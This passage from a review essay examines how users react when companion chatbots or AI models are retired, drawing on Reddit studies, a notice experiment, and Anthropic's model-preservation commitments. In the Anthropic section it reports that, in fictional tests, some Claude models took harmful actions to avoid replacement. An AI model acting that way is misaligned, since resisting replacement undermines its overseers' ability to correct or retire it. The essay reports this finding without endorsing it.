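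Several of the intervals include zero because the team chose which effects to report using a rule that limits how many have the wrong sign, rather than requiring each interval to exclude zero. By my count, their model had 70 effects, of which they reported 22. About one of the 22 probably has the wrong sign, and only seven have intervals that exclude zero. Those seven include the effects of relational discontinuity on suicidal expression and loneliness, and the effect of missing support on loneliness.

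Much of the distress seems to have faded quickly. Where a company offered no support, the extra loneliness shrank by about 3.8% a day, which would eliminate the initial difference in ten or eleven days. The extra depression in events with high relational discontinuity would disappear in about a week. The team found no comparable decline in the extra suicidal expression, but they followed each forum for only two weeks.

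The suicide result is the most worrying and most needs checking. The program learned from the words people use on r/SuicideWatch, and users who lose a companion often write that it has died or that the company killed it, so some of the rise may come from how people describe the chatbot's fate rather than from a wish to harm themselves. Comparing the program's labels with a clinician's reading of a few hundred posts from before and after the events would settle much of this. Until someone does that, it would be reckless to dismiss the result but also wrong to treat it as a count of people in danger.

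Do and colleagues found no clear effect of population vulnerability, but this is only weak evidence that vulnerable users cope well. The robot Moxie, for instance, was made for children aged five to ten, few of whom would have posted on Reddit when its maker closed.

### Removals that passed quietly

Except for shutdowns and complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included an event only if they found a documented negative reaction to it. They reasonably wanted to leave out routine updates, but as a result the study can't be used to estimate how often a removal provokes a backlash. Its averages also describe mostly changes that upset people enough to leave a record, so a typical change probably causes less distress than those averages suggest.

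The rule also affects the comparisons, because small changes were listed only if people objected to them, while shutdowns were listed either way. The small changes on the list are therefore more upsetting than most small changes, and the real gap between small and serious changes may be larger than estimated.

Removals that users accept quietly are hard to find because nobody writes about them. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists 19 versions of its chatbot model, Claude, that the company retired from its API between November 2024 and August 2026. None is among the 30 events. But the list is meant for developers and gives only dates and replacements, so it doesn't show that users took the retirements calmly. At least one person wrote on Reddit that an upgrade to Claude had "destroyed" their AI soulmate.

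Two ChatGPT models offer a closer comparison. OpenAI retired o4-mini on the same day as GPT-4o and with the same notice, but nobody campaigned to keep it. This suggests that neither losing a choice nor getting two weeks' notice is enough to start a large protest. Attachment and selection could both explain the difference, since few users had probably come to o4-mini for company. But o4-mini also had fewer users overall, which would make a protest less likely in any case.

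Reactions to the end of GPT-4o in the API were muted as well, judging by the complaint on OpenAI's developer forum that got no replies. Developers who build software on a model may be annoyed when it is withdrawn, but they can test a replacement and move on. These cases suggest that removals draw little reaction when users treat a model as a replaceable part, but there are too few to estimate how often removals cause a backlash. To estimate that, researchers could use companies' release notes to list everything withdrawn over a year or two, then look for reactions to each item.

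### How users explain the loss

One user can see a change as a temporary fault while another sees the same change as a death. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how people in five Reddit communities, including those for Character.AI and Replika, make sense of such changes. The researchers used a language model to find posts about the end or disruption of a relationship with a chatbot, then read about 800 of them.

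The study's count of more than 80,000 posts about endings came from a language model and is probably much too high. When the researchers read a random sample of 500 posts themselves, 10% were about endings, which would be about 31,000 of the 307,717 posts they searched. The error matters little for the rest of the study, which depends on the posts they read.

Many users distinguished their companion from the technology that ran it. They talked about moving a companion from one service to another, and when it changed, they often blamed the company and assumed that the real companion was still there. One described companions as "trapped behind the Safety Layer". These users see a new safeguard as something to get around, and if the company explains how much safer the chatbot has become, it may only reinforce their belief that the company is to blame.

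People who thought they could reverse the loss kept trying, using old chat logs, new prompts or other services. One user knew that the restored companion would "glitch, and die again" but could not stop. People who believed the loss was final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to find closure most easily, even when it hurt.

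Part of this pattern comes from the kind of posts people write. Someone who asks for help with a repair thinks a repair is possible, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues acknowledge that such requests made users' beliefs about permanence easier to identify. People who left by choice may also have been more ready to leave. The study can't show that telling users a loss is final would help them accept it.

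The researchers nevertheless propose that companies deliberately design how relationships with companions end. The ending should be clear and give users room to mourn and move on. Companions should also treat role-play as practice for real conversations and encourage users to contact friends and family. The researchers' mock-ups show the companion as a cloud, so that users expect it to disperse one day. In one, the companion suggests ending the relationship and tells the user that they will keep the skills they have practiced.

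Nobody has tested these designs, and they assume that users have other people to turn to, though Poonsiriwong and colleagues recognize that some do not. In Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas points out that a company that earns money from engagement is tempted to hold users back when they say goodbye. His team studied six popular platforms and was surprised by the variety of tactics it found. A company could easily turn a carefully designed farewell into another such tactic.

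### Whether notice helps

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *No Time to Say Goodbye*, tested whether advance notice softens the loss of an AI companion. Twenty-six people each talked with a companion that then stopped, either suddenly or after a warning. Those who were warned felt less loss, and the largest difference was in sadness. The overall difference was statistically significant (p = 0.011), and the warning explained about a quarter of the variation that remained after statistical adjustment.

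The warning seemed to help people more if they had formed a stronger one-sided bond with the companion. It lowered their sense of loss by 1.55 standard deviations, compared with 0.81 for the others. But if the participants were evenly divided, each group had only six or seven people, so the difference could easily be chance. The participants also lost a companion they had met in an experiment, while Soulmate's users lost established companions and grieved despite about a week's notice.

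Do and colleagues found no clear immediate benefit from adequate notice. After events without such notice, signs of depression rose by an extra 1.4% a day, although the estimate's interval includes zero. They modeled each event with a single starting date, so they couldn't separate distress at the announcement from distress at the removal. Notice might reduce total distress or only make some of it happen earlier.

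Even so, there is a good case for giving notice, because it has few drawbacks. It lets people save their chats, say goodbye and look for something else. Kim and colleagues found no short-term harm to the company's commercial prospects, though with 26 participants they could have detected only a large effect. Notice also gives users time to object, as they did over Standard Voice Mode. When the behavior is dangerous, notice has a more serious drawback, because users remain exposed to it until the deadline.

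### Whether legacy access prolongs dependence

Legacy access has some support from De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, in which the option to go back lowered expected mourning. Do and colleagues group legacy access with refunds, exports and mental health resources as transition support, and only eight of the 30 events had any. The lower loneliness after those eight events therefore can't be credited to legacy access in particular.

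Critics can object that legacy access strengthens the attachment that makes removal painful. Users have more months to grow attached, and they may believe that enough pressure will save the companion permanently. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' finding about reversible losses gives this objection some support, as does the GPT-4o protest, which was larger in February 2026 than at the first removal the previous August.

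But the remaining users were the most devoted and had had six months to organize, so they could have protested more without having become more attached. Legacy access also removes the immediate reason for the repeated repairs, since the old companion is still there. To find out whether legacy access prolongs dependence, a company would have to give comparable users different lengths of access and track their mood and chatbot use after access ends. No one has published such a trial.

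Announcing a fixed end date on the day legacy access begins looks like the best compromise. It would give attached users time without letting them think the arrangement was permanent. Neither Luka nor OpenAI set an end date when it restored the old version. An end date would not help if the old model is unsafe, because the users most likely to keep using it may be those it puts most at risk.

Legacy access also costs money. A company has to keep chips ready for a model that fewer people use each month, and it has to maintain and monitor two products instead of one.

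### Exports, settings and gradual change

Letting users export their chat history takes fewer resources. Inflection let Pi's users export theirs when it turned to business customers, and the maker of Moxie released OpenMoxie so that owners could keep the robot's basic functions without the company's servers. Exports help users by making it easier to switch, and a struggling company has little reason to object, though a healthy one may prefer to keep its customers.

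Exporting a companion to another chatbot may not preserve it very well. One user in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study only managed to "partially 'reincarnate'" theirs on Google's Gemini. The person caught in a cycle of repairs was also using saved conversations, letters and memories. The company can't know whether a user will keep an archive as a keepsake or use it in another failed attempt to restore the companion.

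Adjustable personality settings, such as ChatGPT's warmth settings, cost less to run than a second model. None of these studies tested them, but they should help people who dislike a new tone more than people who miss a particular companion. Many users in the Reddit study already distinguished their companion from the ordinary chatbot behind it, and to them a chatbot set to "friendly" could still sound like a stranger. Settings also can't restore a behavior that a company removed for safety reasons without reversing that safety decision.

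Gradual change is the most ambiguous of these measures. Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend running old and new models side by side during a transition. *Artificial Intelligence DIsContinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* (Kelly, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compares the sudden end of an AI mental health tool to a therapist ending treatment badly, which also suggests a planned ending would be better. Character.AI's phase-out for minors was partly gradual, reducing their time in steps.

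But users know when their time with a companion is being reduced, whereas if its personality changes slowly, they may spend weeks wondering whether they are imagining it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues think this kind of uncertain loss keeps people from moving on. A company that changes a personality in small steps should therefore tell users, even if doing so provokes some of the backlash it hoped to avoid.

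### Anthropic's commitments on retired models

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it releases publicly, and of those it uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) gives four reasons why retiring a model has a cost:

- Some users value a particular model's character, even when a newer one is more capable.
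- Researchers lose the chance to study it.
- In tests with fictional scenarios, some Claude models took harmful actions to avoid replacement when they had no other way to object.
- Models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

Only the first of these is about the people who protest a removal. Stored weights don't help them unless someone runs the model, and Anthropic describes the promise as a small, low-cost first step. The promise is useful because it lets a company change its mind later. It could also lead users who struggle to accept a loss to keep hoping the model will come back, although nobody has studied this.

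Anthropic also interviews models before retiring them and records any preferences they express, without promising to act on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for more support for users attached to particular models, and the company published a page of advice for people changing models. Developers get at least 60 days' notice before a public model leaves the API.

Mowshowitz praised the commitments in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* as going beyond anything he had seen from other AI companies, but he wanted practical ways for people to keep using old models. Anthropic says it can't offer this for all of them because the cost and complexity rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A reader of the LessWrong copy of his post questioned this, pointing out that OpenAI had on the order of 100 models in its API. OpenAI's example shows that a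 rich company can serve many models at once, but it doesn't show how much that costs.

Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026, but kept available to all paying users of its chatbot and, on request, to developers. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users loved the model and that researchers found it unusually interesting. It does not promise to do the same for other models. This reasoning would apply less to a model with a smaller or less vocal following, even if its users were just as attached.
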